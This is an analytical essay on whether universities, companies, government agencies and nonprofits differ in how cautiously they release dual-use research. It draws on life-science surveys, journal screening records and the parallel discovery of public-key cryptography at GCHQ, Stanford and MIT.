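# Does the kind of organization change how cautiously dual-use research is released?

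## What the question means and how it can be tested

Dual-use research is done for good ends but has results that someone could also use to do harm. For example, an experiment on how a flu virus spreads between mammals can help health officials watch for a pandemic or help a terrorist start one. A program that finds flaws in software can help both the engineers who repair them and the criminals who exploit them. Whoever does such research has to decide how much of it to release, to whom and when. Universities, nonprofits, government agencies and companies all face that decision, but they have different funders, rules and habits. The question is whether the kind of organization affects how cautiously it releases dual-use research.

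Imperiale and Casadevall (2015), in *A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern*, trace the phrase "dual use dilemma" in the life sciences to a 2004 report by the US National Research Council. The phrase grew into "dual use research of concern" (DURC), now the US government's category for life-science work that needs extra review. They think the term itself causes trouble because nearly every useful thing, including a car or a kitchen knife, can also be used to do harm. Picking out the worrying cases therefore takes a judgment about risks and benefits, on which scientists disagree. This complicates any comparison between organizations, because a published paper doesn't show whether the laboratory weighed the danger of releasing a result in full and accepted it, or never noticed it.

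### Four kinds of organization

Organizational form means the category of the body doing the research (university, nonprofit, government body or company) and its legal type within that category. Examples include Rockefeller University; the Allen Institute, a nonprofit that studies the brain; the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a US government agency; and Google DeepMind, an AI laboratory owned by the company Alphabet.

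Many organizations are harder to classify. The OECD's *Institutional sectors and classifications for R&D statistics* (2015), a chapter of the manual that governments follow when they count research spending, sorts them by a few rules. An organization belongs to higher education, whoever owns it, if it teaches degree courses or if its research is run by an organization that does. Of the rest, those that sell their output at a meaningful price are businesses. The others belong to government if the government controls them, and to the private nonprofit sector if it does not. The manual defines a nonprofit as an organization whose founders, controllers and funders may not take a profit from it. A nonprofit trade association that serves businesses still counts as a business. So does a public benefit corporation, a US for-profit company whose charter also binds it to a stated public purpose.

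The OECD also advises statisticians to record who controls a research unit, since a parent body can influence how the unit manages and shares information. Who controls a unit may matter more for release decisions than how the unit is classified. If a nonprofit owns a company, or a corporation owns a laboratory, the organization named on a paper may not be the one that decided to publish it.

### What release caution looks like

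Release caution means delaying, trimming, restricting or withholding a result, or consulting outsiders before release, because of possible harm. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) advises the US government on dual-use work in the life sciences. Its report *Responsible Communication of Life Sciences Research with Dual Use Potential* describes the release decision as "not necessarily a binary (yes/no) one" and divides it into choices about content, timing and distribution. In computer security, CERT/CC, a center that handles reports of software flaws, makes much the same division in its guide *Why Coordinate Vulnerability Disclosures?*, which covers how much to release, to whom, and when.

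Five kinds of behavior leave a trace that an outsider can look for, and each has an innocent twin.

| Behavior | What to record | Ordinary reasons that look the same |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Time from finding to release | Slow peer review, a pending patent |
| Omitted detail | Which parts the team left out: code, data, method | Habit, page limits, a follow-up paper |
| Restricted access | Who may see or use the result, and on what terms | Paid licences |
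| Outside consultation | Whom the team asked, and whether the advice changed anything | Routine legal review |
| Non-publication | Who decided against release, and when | Dull or failed results |

The right-hand column matters because full openness was never the norm. *The tension between openness and prudence in AI research* (2019) observes that AI researchers often do not choose the most open option even when following their usual practices. A missing dataset is therefore weak evidence of caution unless we know what teams in that field usually share.

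Which part a team omits also matters. Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019), in *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research*, distinguish three hazards. A product hazard is something a person can misuse directly, such as a finished hacking tool. A data hazard is detailed information, such as a blueprint or a trained model, that people with some skill can misuse. An attention hazard is the idea itself, which can alert someone who had not thought of it. A team that withholds its program but publishes the full method therefore stops amateurs but few others.

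The options for release differ between settings, as the NSABB notes. A company that runs its product on its own servers can let customers use a capability without seeing how it works, but a university group with a paper and no servers has no such middle option. If the company restricts access and the university group publishes, the reason may be their equipment rather than their attitudes.

More caution is not always better. The NSABB wants restriction to be rare because other scientists need to check and use results. CERT/CC cites Carnegie Mellon University research which found that neither immediate public disclosure nor permanent secrecy is best for society.

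### Telling caution from commercial secrecy

Commercial secrecy means withholding a result to protect profit or competitive position. From outside, it can look the same as caution. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) describes a six-month embargo that DeepMind placed on some strategically sensitive generative AI papers to keep competitors from benefiting. A six-month delay for fear of misuse would have left the same gap in the public record. Three checks help to distinguish commercial secrecy from caution.

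*Does the stated reason concern harm?* *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) recommends that people who bring restrictions into AI research state their reasons publicly, so that others can evaluate them. The DeepMind embargo clearly fails this check. But a company that wants to hide a method for profit can always cite safety, so a vague appeal to misuse should count for less than a specific danger that an outside expert could assess.

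*Did the organization tell the people who could fix the problem?* This check comes from coordinated disclosure, the computer security practice of telling the maker of a flawed product first and publishing after an agreed delay. CERT/CC's *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* describes how the finder and the maker negotiate a timetable and then publish together. Sharing a finding privately is good evidence of caution because the finder gives up exclusive knowledge, and a firm guarding an advantage has little reason to brief a rival. The check works less well where nobody can issue a repair. With a new virus, for example, the nearest equivalent is telling public health officials who need to prepare.

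One test is whether the restriction eased when the danger fell. The NSABB suggests deferring communication until a clearly defined endpoint, such as a change in conditions that lowers the risk. A restriction motivated by caution would be expected to end at about that point, while one motivated by commercial secrecy would be expected to end when the commercial advantage does. The test can't separate the two motives if both happen at once, for instance when rivals catch up and the method becomes common knowledge. Some dangers also don't fall. Ovadya and Whittlestone describe an "access ratchet", in which a technology that has become easy to obtain generally can't be made scarce again. An organization that takes this seriously may keep a restriction in place for years in good faith.

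Motives for restricting research can also be mixed. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes a four-level disclosure ladder for AI safety work that has to allow for both hazardous information and commercial confidentiality, because a single result can raise both concerns. When a restriction protects both the public and the organization's commercial interests, the checks can show that concern about harm was present, but not that it was decisive.

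### Why organizations might differ

Academics earn credit by publishing first. According to *Information Disclosure and the Economics of Science and Technology*, this is the main difference between scientists, who hurry to disclose, and technologists, who seek private returns from their findings. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2025), Hill and Stein found that structural biology teams whose rivals published first received 21 percent fewer citations. In *Race to the Bottom* (2025), they found that scientists complete the most promising protein structures faster and less well, and that this pattern is weaker among scientists whose jobs put less weight on publishing first. On this reasoning, university scientists would be the least willing to delay releasing a dangerous result.

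Universities might instead be more cautious because they have to follow more rules. The National Academies' *The Current Policy Environment* (2017) explains that US policies on DURC cover research with federal funding and research at institutions that receive it. A university that depends on federal grants therefore has to follow review procedures that a privately funded company can ignore. *For Money or Glory?* argues that competition to be first can also make academics secretive, but hiding unfinished work from rivals isn't a form of caution, either in universities or in business.

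A company whose release injures someone can lose business and face a lawsuit, and its managers and lawyers can stop a paper. But the company also earns its money by releasing things, and delay can lose the market to a competitor. Not all companies want to keep their science private. Sauermann and Stephan (2010), in *Twins or Strangers?*, point out that young firms may gain from papers and patents, which signal their worth to investors and partners. Openness also helps companies recruit scientists who want to publish.

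Only governments have the legal power to make information secret by classifying it, so their laboratories could be the most closed. But the US power has limits, and the Freedom of Information Act requires federal agencies to give the records they hold to anyone who asks, unless the records are classified or fall under another exemption. An agency that does not classify a result may therefore be less able than a company to keep it quiet.

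Nonprofits have no shareholders expecting a return, so they can follow their missions when deciding what to release. A nonprofit that exists to protect the public can withhold a hazardous finding, while one that exists to make knowledge free to all publishes findings that a company would have kept private. Donors also influence these decisions because they like to see results.

### What else could explain a difference

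A confounder is something that varies with organizational form and could itself explain a difference in caution. The most obvious is subject matter. Bikard (2018), in *Made in academia*, a study of how inventors use science, observes that academic and industrial scientists typically work on different projects, so simply comparing their papers reveals little. If government laboratories study weapons and universities study soil, the government laboratories will look more cautious even if both follow the same principles.

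A funder's rules can affect how cautiously research is released, whatever the kind of organization. Grant conditions may require a scientist to limit circulation and alert an agency if a result seems to warrant classification. Czarnitzki, Grimpe and Pellens (2014) argue in *Access to research inputs* that industry funding can restrict what academics share, so a university laboratory on a company contract may behave like the company. An organization whose own customers use a flawed product also wants time to repair it, a stake that an outsider who finds the flaw does not have.

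The norms of a field may also affect how cautiously its research is released. Ovadya and Whittlestone describe biosafety as having designated risk levels, safety officers and audits, and computer security as having established channels for reporting flaws. Machine learning in 2019 had little of either. Cryptographers at a company and a university may handle release more like each other than like biologists at their own institutions. Journals also affect release through their decisions about what to print.

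Finally, people choose where to work. Someone who cares little about publishing may prefer industry, and someone who wants to keep secrets for a country may join an intelligence agency. Sauermann and Stephan also discuss "accommodation", in which scientists become more commercial in outlook after they join industry. The two processes look alike in data from a single point in time, but only accommodation is an effect of the organization.

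Controlling for all of these before looking for an effect of form would be a mistake. Having customers is part of being a company, so if companies are careful because their customers can sue, a comparison that holds customers constant removes the reason the form matters. Subject matter can be held constant without this problem, because a university and a company can study the same virus. The question therefore has two versions, which may have different answers. The broad one is whether companies as they actually operate are more cautious than universities, and the narrow one is whether the legal form would matter if everything else were equal.

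### Three ways to test it

**Independent rediscovery** is the same finding made separately by two or more groups. Suppose that the caution an organization shows is the sum of an effect of its form (F), an effect of the discovery (D) and an effect of everything else (E). For two groups, 1 and 2, with the same discovery, D cancels out:

C₁ − C₂ = (F₁ − F₂) + (E₁ − E₂)

The comparison removes differences in subject matter, but E still includes funders, customers, field norms and staff, so even a perfect match cannot isolate the effect of legal form.

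Bikard built such a comparison for a different purpose, to see whether inventors pay less attention to academic papers than to industrial ones. Starting from 42,106 articles in 15 leading journals, Bikard looked for papers that other scientists regularly cite side by side, that have no author in common, and that were published no more than a calendar year apart. The search found 39 sets of "paper twins" with at least one paper from academia and one from industry. The twins appeared 2.2 months apart on average. When postdoctoral researchers compared anonymized versions, they judged one paper more detailed than its twin in 32 percent of cases. In a study of release, that difference would be ambiguous, because the team that published more detail may have been less cautious or may just have known more.

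A harder problem is that both twins must have been published, and within about a year of each other. This excludes the most cautious decisions, such as a company burying a result or an agency classifying one for two decades. Historical cases can fill part of the gap when the hidden twin later comes to light, as it did with public-key cryptography, but nobody knows how many never do. *Idea Twins*, which describes the method, notes that scholars rarely study simultaneous discoveries, and Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, explains that Bikard's larger list of 10,927 pairs is hard to use for estimating how common such discoveries are.

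Timing also distorts the comparison. Once one group has published a result, another group protects nobody by withholding it. Records of rediscovery therefore need to include which group published first and whether the second group knew about that publication.

**Following one organization or person through different settings** holds other things constant. A scientist who moves from a university to a company brings the same character and much the same expertise. A laboratory whose owner, market or legal status changes keeps many of its staff, at least for a while. If behavior shifts soon after the setting does, personality is an unlikely explanation. But the setting rarely changes alone. People move because they want something different, and organizations change their form because their costs or ambitions have already changed. Accommodation to a new setting, if real, may also take years to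 appear, by which time the field's norms and the dangers of the research have changed. Bell Labs and a few other famous laboratories have long records, but famous laboratories are seldom typical.

**Surveys across sectors** can show whether a difference is widespread and how much of it remains after adjusting for what the survey measured. Sauermann and Stephan used answers from more than 5,000 life and physical scientists with doctorates, who filled in the same questionnaire whether they worked in universities or companies. The questionnaire covered the type of research separately from patents and papers, so researchers can compare people in different sectors who do similar work. They cannot adjust for anything the survey left out. Respondents may also describe their own conduct too favorably, and people who handle classified work may be unable to answer. Above all, most scientists never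 face a seriously dangerous result, so a survey of ordinary publishing mostly records commercial secrecy and academic rivalry. A sector that keeps more ordinary secrets does not necessarily take more care with a hazardous finding.

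## What surveys of universities, companies and government laboratories show

In 2007 the US National Research Council and the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) e-mailed 10,000 AAAS members in the life sciences a link to a questionnaire on bioterrorism and dual-use research. About 16 percent completed it. The National Academies published the results in 2009 in *Dual Use Research in the Life Sciences*.

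### What life scientists changed

One question was whether scientists had changed how they conducted or managed research because someone might use it for bioterrorism. They could choose from nine changes, such as dropping an experiment or withholding a manuscript from a journal. Of the 1,744 people who answered, 260 (15 percent) reported at least one change.

Of the 204 scientists in industry, 19 percent reported a change, compared with 21 percent of the 121 in government, 12 percent of the 1,002 in academia and 9 percent of the 65 who worked elsewhere. The tables have no separate row for nonprofits.

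Most members of the committee that ran the survey had expected fewer changes, as had other specialists. In a show of hands at a biosecurity conference in Budapest in March 2008, 43 of 59 people guessed that fewer than ten US life scientists had taken such steps.

These percentages suggest that scientists in companies and government are more cautious than those in universities. But many of the nine changes have little to do with release.

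| Change | Number of scientists | Share of the 1,744 |
|---|---|---|
| Limited conversations about the research | 156 | 9% |
| Decided against working with particular people | 72 | 4% |
| Decided against a project or experiment | 69 | 4% |
| Decided against seeking funding | 58 | 3% |
| Moved away from a research area | 49 | 3% |
| Modified a conference presentation | 40 | 2% |
| Modified a manuscript | 38 | 2% |
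| Decided against presenting at a conference | 31 | 2% |
| Decided against submitting a manuscript | 24 | 1% |

Dropping a project or turning down a collaborator happens before there is any result to release. Changes to manuscripts, the clearest examples of caution about release, were among the rarest of the nine changes. The sector percentages combine all nine, so they can't show whether company scientists withheld more papers than academics or only talked less about their work.

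### How much subject matter could explain

The share of scientists who called their current work dual-use, meaning open to misuse, also differed by sector. It was 31 percent in government, 26 percent in industry and 13 percent in academia. This matters because 38 percent of those who called their work dual-use had changed something, compared with 11 percent of everyone else.

The National Academies did not work out how much of the gap between sectors this explains. The estimate that follows is new arithmetic on their published percentages, not a finding of the survey. Suppose that sector made no difference, so that 38 percent of people with dual-use work and 11 percent of the rest changed something wherever they worked. If a share *s* of a sector's scientists do dual-use work, the predicted rate of change is:

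38% × *s* + 11% × (1 − *s*)

For industry this gives 38 × 0.26 + 11 × 0.74, or about 18 percent. For academia it gives 14.5 percent and for government about 19 percent. The predicted gap with academia is therefore 3.5 points for industry, compared with 7 in the survey, and about 5 points for government, compared with 9. By this estimate, subject matter accounts for roughly half of each gap.

The estimate assumes that dual-use work is equally dangerous in every sector and that scientists everywhere respond to it in the same way. Its 38 and 11 percent figures also come from all sectors pooled together. If companies and agencies are more cautious for reasons other than subject matter, the 38 percent already includes some of that extra caution, because those sectors supply a disproportionate share of the people with dual-use work. The estimate would then overstate the effect of subject matter.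 A smaller problem is that only people currently doing or managing research answered the dual-use question, while the rates for each sector include some who were not.

Sampling error is a bigger problem. The industry figure represents about 39 people who changed something, and the government figure about 25. Even if the respondents were a random sample, the 7-point gap between industry and academia would have a margin of error of about 6 points, and the 9-point gap between government and academia would have a margin of more than 7. Subtracting the part of each gap that subject matter predicts leaves 3.5 points for industry and 4 for government, with margins of about 6 and 8. The remaining gaps could be zero or as large as the original ones.

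The result also changes greatly if dual-use is defined by the seven types of experiment that the NSABB had singled out for special review, such as making a pathogen easier to transmit or a vaccine less effective. The questionnaire listed these types. Of the 82 people whose work included at least one, 34 percent had changed something, compared with 14 percent of the rest.

| Sector | Reported a change | Called their work dual-use | Change predicted from that | Did an experiment on the NSABB list | Change predicted from that |
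|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 19% | 26% | 18% | 6% | 15% |
| Academia | 12% | 13% | 14.5% | 6% | 15% |
| Government | 21% | 31% | 19% | 11% | 16% |

Company and university scientists were equally likely to do experiments on the list, so doing such work explains none of the gap between them. It explains about one point of the nine-point gap between government and academic scientists.

Neither measure is clearly better. The NSABB's list covers microbes and toxins, and the National Academies point out that it leaves out some research with real potential for misuse, including pharmaceutical work on how to formulate or disperse a substance. Companies may do more of that work. But scientists use their own judgment in calling their work dual-use, and 30 percent of the people whose work was on the list did not call it that. Company and government scientists may have thought about the issue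 more, perhaps because their employers train them to. If so, their readiness to see a danger is part of the caution the survey was meant to measure, and adjusting for it removes a real difference between organizations.

The causation could also be reversed, since someone who has already cancelled an experiment for fear of bioterrorism has a good reason to describe the work as dual-use. This would make the difference between 38 and 11 percent too large, whatever the sector.

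### Who answered, and what they could not show

The organizers could e-mail only 24,194 of the nearly 65,000 AAAS life scientists, because the rest had not given the society an e-mail address. Most of those they invited did not reply. AAAS separated names from answers to protect anonymity, so no one could compare those who replied with those who did not. The National Academies therefore reported the raw answers and declined to generalize from them to AAAS members or to US life scientists as a whole.

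The survey may have attracted people with an interest in the subject. A quarter of respondents said they had worked with select agents, the pathogens and toxins that the US government regulates most tightly, while the committee estimated that fewer than 10 percent of US life scientists could legally do so. Some respondents may have been counting work from before registration became compulsory, or may not have known exactly which agents were on the government's list. If the survey did attract worried people, its 15 percent overstates how many scientists changed something. The comparison between sectors is distorted only if worry affected who replied more in one sector than in another, for example if company scientists needed permission to take part and asked for it only when they cared about the subject.

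Nobody checked the answers against laboratory records or drafts of papers. A respondent who ticked "modified a manuscript" might have removed a recipe for a toxin or softened a sentence in the introduction. The survey also did not record how long scientists withheld anything, who made the decision or whether they consulted an outsider.

### How rarely journals step in

Journals' counts of the manuscripts they receive provide a partial check on the survey. By 2008 the American Society for Microbiology had screened more than 16,000 manuscripts at its 11 journals for dual-use research. According to the National Academies, authors made minor changes to four of them, and two more went unpublished.

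In those two cases, the authors were unwilling to give full details of their methods, and the society would not publish without them because it held that a paper nobody can repeat undermines science. Counting the unpublished papers as simple censorship, or as evidence of cautious journals, would be a mistake.

Rappert (2014), in *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*, gives a different but still tiny figure for the same journals, with three of 16,000 manuscripts receiving extra biosecurity review. Rappert also reports that the Nature Publishing Group identified 28 of 74,000 biological submissions (about one in 2,600) between 2005 and 2008 as having dual-use potential, and rejected none of them for that reason.

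The Wellcome Trust, a British charity that funds medical research, also found little to worry about. By the end of 2006 it had picked out three proposals for extra security scrutiny and judged that none posed a concern overall. Between 2009 and early 2014 it flagged two more and rejected both because the science was not good enough.

Few journals looked for dangerous papers, so low reported numbers don't prove that such papers are rare. *One Study, Two Paths* (Holtcamp, 2012) describes a survey of 400 life-science journals by David Resnik, a bioethicist at the US National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences, and colleagues. Of the 155 journals that answered, 7.7 percent (about 12) had a written policy on dual-use manuscripts, and 5.8 percent had reviewed such a paper in the previous five years. One editor had handled such papers but had never heard the term "dual use". *Rapid Proliferation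 of Pandemic Research* (2021) still found that only a minority of life-science journals had written policies.

Systematic searches do turn up more, and Holtcamp describes two. In one, researchers reviewed 3,444 annual progress summaries that scientists sent to the US National Institutes of Health in 2009 and flagged 2.9 percent as possibly dual-use. In the other, researchers flagged 1.6 percent of 734 registration documents as possible DURC, then looked more closely and concluded that nobody could readily use any of that research to harm the public. By comparison, 16 percent of the scientists in the 2007 survey called their own work dual-use. Much of that work was probably only mildly hazardous, so we may learn little from the sector gap about how a company or university would treat a truly dangerous result.

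Thirty-eight survey respondents said that they had modified a manuscript because of concerns about misuse, while editors at the microbiology journals recorded four such changes in 16,000 papers. The first figure counts people over their careers and the second counts papers at one publisher, so they aren't directly comparable. Authors can also cut details before they submit, and editors never see those changes. This suggests that most caution about release in the life sciences is exercised inside the laboratory, where employers have the most influence and outsiders have the least information.

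The journal counts don't show whether employers use that influence differently, because they aren't broken down by where authors worked. The same editors also handle papers from universities, companies and agencies, so if all three publish through the same few journals, the journals' rules should make the sectors look more alike.

### What biosafety staff report

Biosafety and biosecurity professionals, the staff responsible for the safe handling and protection of dangerous biological material, also know how their organizations manage risky work. In March and April 2024, 541 of them answered a questionnaire about their workplaces. That was about half of those invited, a much higher response rate than in 2007. The analysis covered the 520 who worked in the United States.

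One question was whether the respondent's workplace reviews experiments for dual-use concerns when the federal DURC policy does not cover them. Such reviews are a plausible sign of caution. The answers differed by sector and by the size of the biosafety team.

| Group | Reviewed beyond the policy | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Private for-profit | 12 of 44 | 27% |
| Private nonprofit | 43 of 83 | 52% |
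| Public | 76 of 166 | 46% |
| One biosafety professional | 10 of 50 | 20% |
| Two | 27 of 60 | 45% |
| Three | 17 of 35 | 49% |
| Five or more | 53 of 94 | 56% |

The table leaves out four-person teams because the published count for them (10 of 50) contradicts the published percentage (65.71).

For-profit organizations were the least likely to go beyond the policy. The "public" and "nonprofit" groups don't match government agencies and charities exactly, because state universities are public and most private universities are nonprofits. When the same answers are sorted by type of work, 93 of 180 academic institutions said they went beyond the policy, compared with 14 of 35 government institutions and 7 of 25 commercial ones.

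These results seem to contradict the 2007 survey, in which company scientists reported more changes than academics. Both can be right, because the 2007 survey asked individuals about their own conduct and the 2024 survey asked safety staff about institutional procedure. Company scientists may talk less about a risky project even if their organization has no formal review for it, and professors may change nothing even if their university has a busy review committee. Which sector looks more cautious therefore depends partly on whether a survey asks about individual conduct or institutional procedure.

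Team size is a rival explanation for the 2024 result. The share reporting extra reviews differs by 36 points between one-person teams and teams of five or more, compared with 25 points between for-profit and nonprofit institutions. The published results don't break down team size by sector, so they can't separate the two effects directly, but a rough calculation, also new, can help. Outside one-person teams (and leaving out teams of four), 97 of 189 respondents, or 51 percent, reported extra reviews. If team size had the same effect in every sector and explained the whole for-profit result, about three-quarters of for-profit respondents would have to work alone. Among all respondents who had a biosafety team and gave its size, fewer than one in five worked alone. Small teams may well explain some of the for-profit shortfall, but they are unlikely to explain all of it.

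It is also unclear whether large teams cause more review. Of people in one-person teams, 14 percent said that their institution did research subject to the DURC policy, against 56 percent in teams of five or more. Institutions with dangerous research probably hire more safety staff and also have more borderline experiments to review. For-profit institutions were less likely to do this research (9 of 49) than nonprofits (25 of 92) or public institutions (89 of 209), which may also help explain why they did fewer extra reviews. Nonprofits fit this pattern less well, since they were less likely to do DURC than public institutions but slightly more likely to review beyond the policy.

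Respondents at companies without federal research money may also have been unsure how to answer the question, because any review there goes beyond what the DURC policy requires. Several people from one institution could take part, so the fractions are of respondents, not organizations.

Most importantly, the question in the 2024 survey measures whether experiments are reviewed, not how cautiously results are released. Biosafety staff mostly judge whether and how an experiment should go ahead. A university can review every borderline experiment and still publish all the results in full, while a company with no review can let its lawyers stop a paper. The survey shows that for-profit institutions are less likely to have one procedure that could lead to cautious release, but not that they release dangerous results more freely.

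### Ordinary secrecy is much more common

Scientists withhold information and materials from each other far more often for reasons unrelated to misuse than out of concern about it. Eric Campbell of Massachusetts General Hospital and colleagues surveyed geneticists and other life scientists at the 100 US universities that received the most money from the National Institutes of Health in 1998. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Study examines data withholding in academic genetics* (2002), 47 percent of the geneticists who had asked other academics for information, data or materials behind a published result had been refused at least once in the previous three years. Twenty-eight percent of geneticists said that such refusals had left them unable to confirm published research.

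But only 12 percent said they had refused a request themselves. Both figures could be accurate if a few people with popular materials turned away many colleagues. Scientists may also forget their refusals or prefer not to admit them, which is a reason to be careful with the 2007 survey's self-reports. Those could be too low or too high, since a scientist might hide an ordinary refusal but be proud of having kept a dangerous detail from terrorists.

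Companies publish less than universities whether or not their work is dangerous. *A multidimensional view of industrial and academic science* (Sauermann and Stephan, 2011) used the questionnaire described earlier, which the US National Science Foundation (NSF) ran in 2003. Over five years, 92 percent of the academics had published at least one paper, compared with 62 percent of the industrial scientists. More industrial scientists than academics had made at least one patent application (50 percent compared with 16 percent).

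Some of this difference comes from the type of work. More than 90 percent of the industrial scientists did applied research or development, while about two-thirds of the academics did basic research. Development work is much less likely to lead to a paper. After adjusting for the type of research and characteristics such as experience and training, Sauermann and Stephan predicted that 71 percent of industrial scientists would publish, compared with 92 percent of academics. The adjustment narrowed the gap from 30 points to 21. The rest could reflect company policy, but also anything the questionnaire did not cover.

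The gap between companies and universities also varied by field. In the life sciences, 71 percent of industrial scientists and 94 percent of academics had published, a gap of 23 points. In the physical sciences, the figures were 54 and 90 percent, a gap of 36 points. In *Conflicting Logics?*, the version they published in 2013, Sauermann and Stephan argue that the usual contrast between industry and academia overstates the differences between the sectors and ignores the variety within each.

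Even so, a hazardous result is more likely to stay unpublished by default at a company than at a university. Nearly four in ten industrial scientists published nothing in five years, for reasons that may have been unrelated to danger. Not publishing may protect the public, but in such cases it is not caution about releasing dangerous research, and it could end as soon as publishing becomes profitable. It may also have become more common since 2003. *Vanishing industries and the rising monopoly of universities in published research* (2018) concludes that universities are approaching a monopoly on scientific articles while companies hold a growing share of patents, and attributes this to companies sharing less of their research rather than doing less.

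According to *What, Me Worry?* (2021), a review of research on ties between industry and academia, researchers with industry funding were twice as likely as others to refuse requests for data or materials, and twice as likely to delay publication. Industry funding may make university researchers more secretive, but companies may also choose to fund work that is already valuable enough to guard. *What Drives Academic Data Sharing?* (2015) reviews evidence consistent with the second explanation. Haeussler found that scientists were less likely to share information as its competitive value rose, and more likely to share it when the person asking was an academic.

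Synthetic biology, the engineering of living things, is a field where such habits could affect dual-use research. *"Open science" meets commercial realities* (2025) reports that in Australia, funders require university scientists in this field to disclose data, while commercialization offices want them to withhold anything a patent might protect. Some scientists avoid the commercialization office and judge for themselves what has commercial value and what to make public. Others appear to share while withholding what matters, a practice described in the study as "sharing by not sharing". Their papers satisfy the open-science requirement, and a survey that counted publications would record them as open.

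## The same discovery made in an agency, a company and a university

Most people who answer surveys about dual-use research have never had a dangerous result of their own, so cryptography and computer security offer more direct evidence. On at least three occasions, separate groups in these fields made the same sensitive discovery, and we now know how each group handled it. These groups include an intelligence agency, several companies and several universities.

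### Public-key cryptography at GCHQ, Stanford and MIT

In traditional cryptography, two people who want to exchange coded messages need a shared secret key, which someone has to deliver safely. Public-key cryptography removes the need for this delivery. Each person publishes one key and keeps a matching key private. Anyone can encrypt a message with the published key, but only the private key can decrypt it.

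Landau's *Zero Knowledge and the Department of Defense* describes the best-known version, RSA, named after Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The recipient multiplies two large prime numbers to get *n* and publishes *n* along with a second number, *a*. The sender turns the message into a number, raises it to the power *a*, divides by *n* and sends the remainder. The recipient uses the two primes to work out a third number, *x*, that reverses the process. For example, if the primes are 3 and 11, *n* is 33, *a* can be 3 and *x* is then 7. A message of 4 becomes 64, which leaves a remainder of 31 when divided by 33. The recipient raises 31 to the seventh power and divides by 33, which leaves the original 4. To find *x*, an eavesdropper would apparently have to recover the two primes from *n*, which nobody in the 1970s could do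 for a typical number of a hundred digits.

The idea of public-key cryptography first arose at the Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ), Britain's counterpart to the NSA. James Ellis, a mathematician there, proposed in 1970 that it was possible. Clifford Cocks found a scheme much like RSA in 1973, and in 1974 Malcolm Williamson found another that resembles the method later published from Stanford. They called the idea "non-secret encryption", but GCHQ kept it secret until December 1997. Ellis died a few days before the agency released his account of the discovery, according to Schneier (1998) in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*. Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers* counts six GCHQ papers in the series, written between 1970 and 1987. GCHQ did not put Ellis's original reports online until March 2016 (Baker, 2016, *UK GCHQ finally declassifies Ellis papers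 on public key crypto*).

Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published the idea of public-key cryptography in November 1976. They did not know about the British work, according to the Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*, and Diffie later accepted that GCHQ had made the discovery independently. The MIT group announced RSA in April 1977, and *Scientific American* described it that August. The three inventors offered a technical report to anyone who sent a stamped envelope, and 7,000 people asked for it.

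GCHQ therefore held back everything for more than twenty years, while the university researchers published almost at once. But the organizations differed in much more than legal form. The GCHQ mathematicians worked for a body whose main job was to supply secure codes to the government and armed forces. In Ellis's account, other scientists' work gains its value by spreading, whereas a codemaker gains most by keeping adversaries ignorant. Hellman's group had banks and businesses in mind. Funding does less to explain the gap, because the US government paid for much of the open work. Johnson (1998), in *American Cryptology during the Cold War, 1945-1989*, an internal NSA history later declassified, records that the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Office of Naval Research jointly funded RSA.

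GCHQ's silence after 1976 is harder to explain as caution. Once Diffie and Hellman had published, secrecy hid little except that GCHQ had also had the idea, yet the agency waited another 21 years. Ellis wrote in December 1977 that colleagues were considering applications, so GCHQ may have wanted to hide how far British systems would rely on the method. It may also have had no particular reason to reopen the file. A GCHQ spokesman linked the 1997 release to a drive for openness across government, which suggests that the restriction ended because policy changed, not because the danger fell.

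### The NSA tries to slow the universities

The Stanford researchers had considered the possible harm. According to Stanford Magazine's *Keeping Secrets* (2014), Hellman had tried to avoid encroaching on the NSA's work, but agency staff would not say which areas of research to avoid. The agency admitted that Diffie and Hellman had used no classified material, yet it regarded their technique as classified. Consulting the relevant agency before publishing is one sign of release caution, but an academic who did so could get no useful answer.

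In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which had published Hellman's papers and was about to hold a symposium at Cornell University. Meyer warned that publishing work on encryption might break arms export rules. The letter gave only a home address, but reporters at *Science* soon found that Meyer worked for the NSA, and many academics took the letter as a covert official threat. *Involvement of NSA in the Development of the Data Encryption Standard* (1978), a staff inquiry by the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, concluded that Meyer had acted alone. Johnson agrees, but adds that Meyer had been pressing the same argument inside the agency, where staff were looking for ways to stop cryptography from going public.

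Hellman asked Stanford's lawyer, John Schwartz, whether the group could go on publishing. Schwartz replied three days before the symposium that publication was legal but prosecution under the arms-export law was conceivable. Stanford would defend the researchers in court, but they would have to pay any fines and serve any jail sentences themselves. Schwartz also advised against letting the two graduate students, Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig, present their own papers. They were not Stanford employees, so the university might have found it harder to justify paying their legal bills, and a long court case would hurt a new PhD more than a tenured professor. The students at first wanted to speak anyway, but after talking to their families, they stood on stage in October 1977 while Hellman gave the talks, and no one was prosecuted.

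MIT was briefly more careful. Landau reports in *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency* that Rivest stopped sending out copies of the paper on the advice of MIT's lawyers. The group later resumed mailing and presented its results. The pause was meant to protect the researchers and MIT from the law, rather than being caution about releasing the research itself. Like a company, a university has lawyers and a reputation to protect, and the legal risk here delayed one paper by months at most.

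After becoming director of the NSA in July 1977, Bobby Inman asked senior staff for options. They suggested doing nothing, seeking a new law, or trying voluntary cooperation. Inman first sought a law. The NSA's draft would have created a board with power to restrict sensitive cryptologic material for up to five years, and set penalties of five years in prison and a $10,000 fine. The proposal failed because Congress and the Carter administration both wanted to loosen Pentagon controls on commerce.

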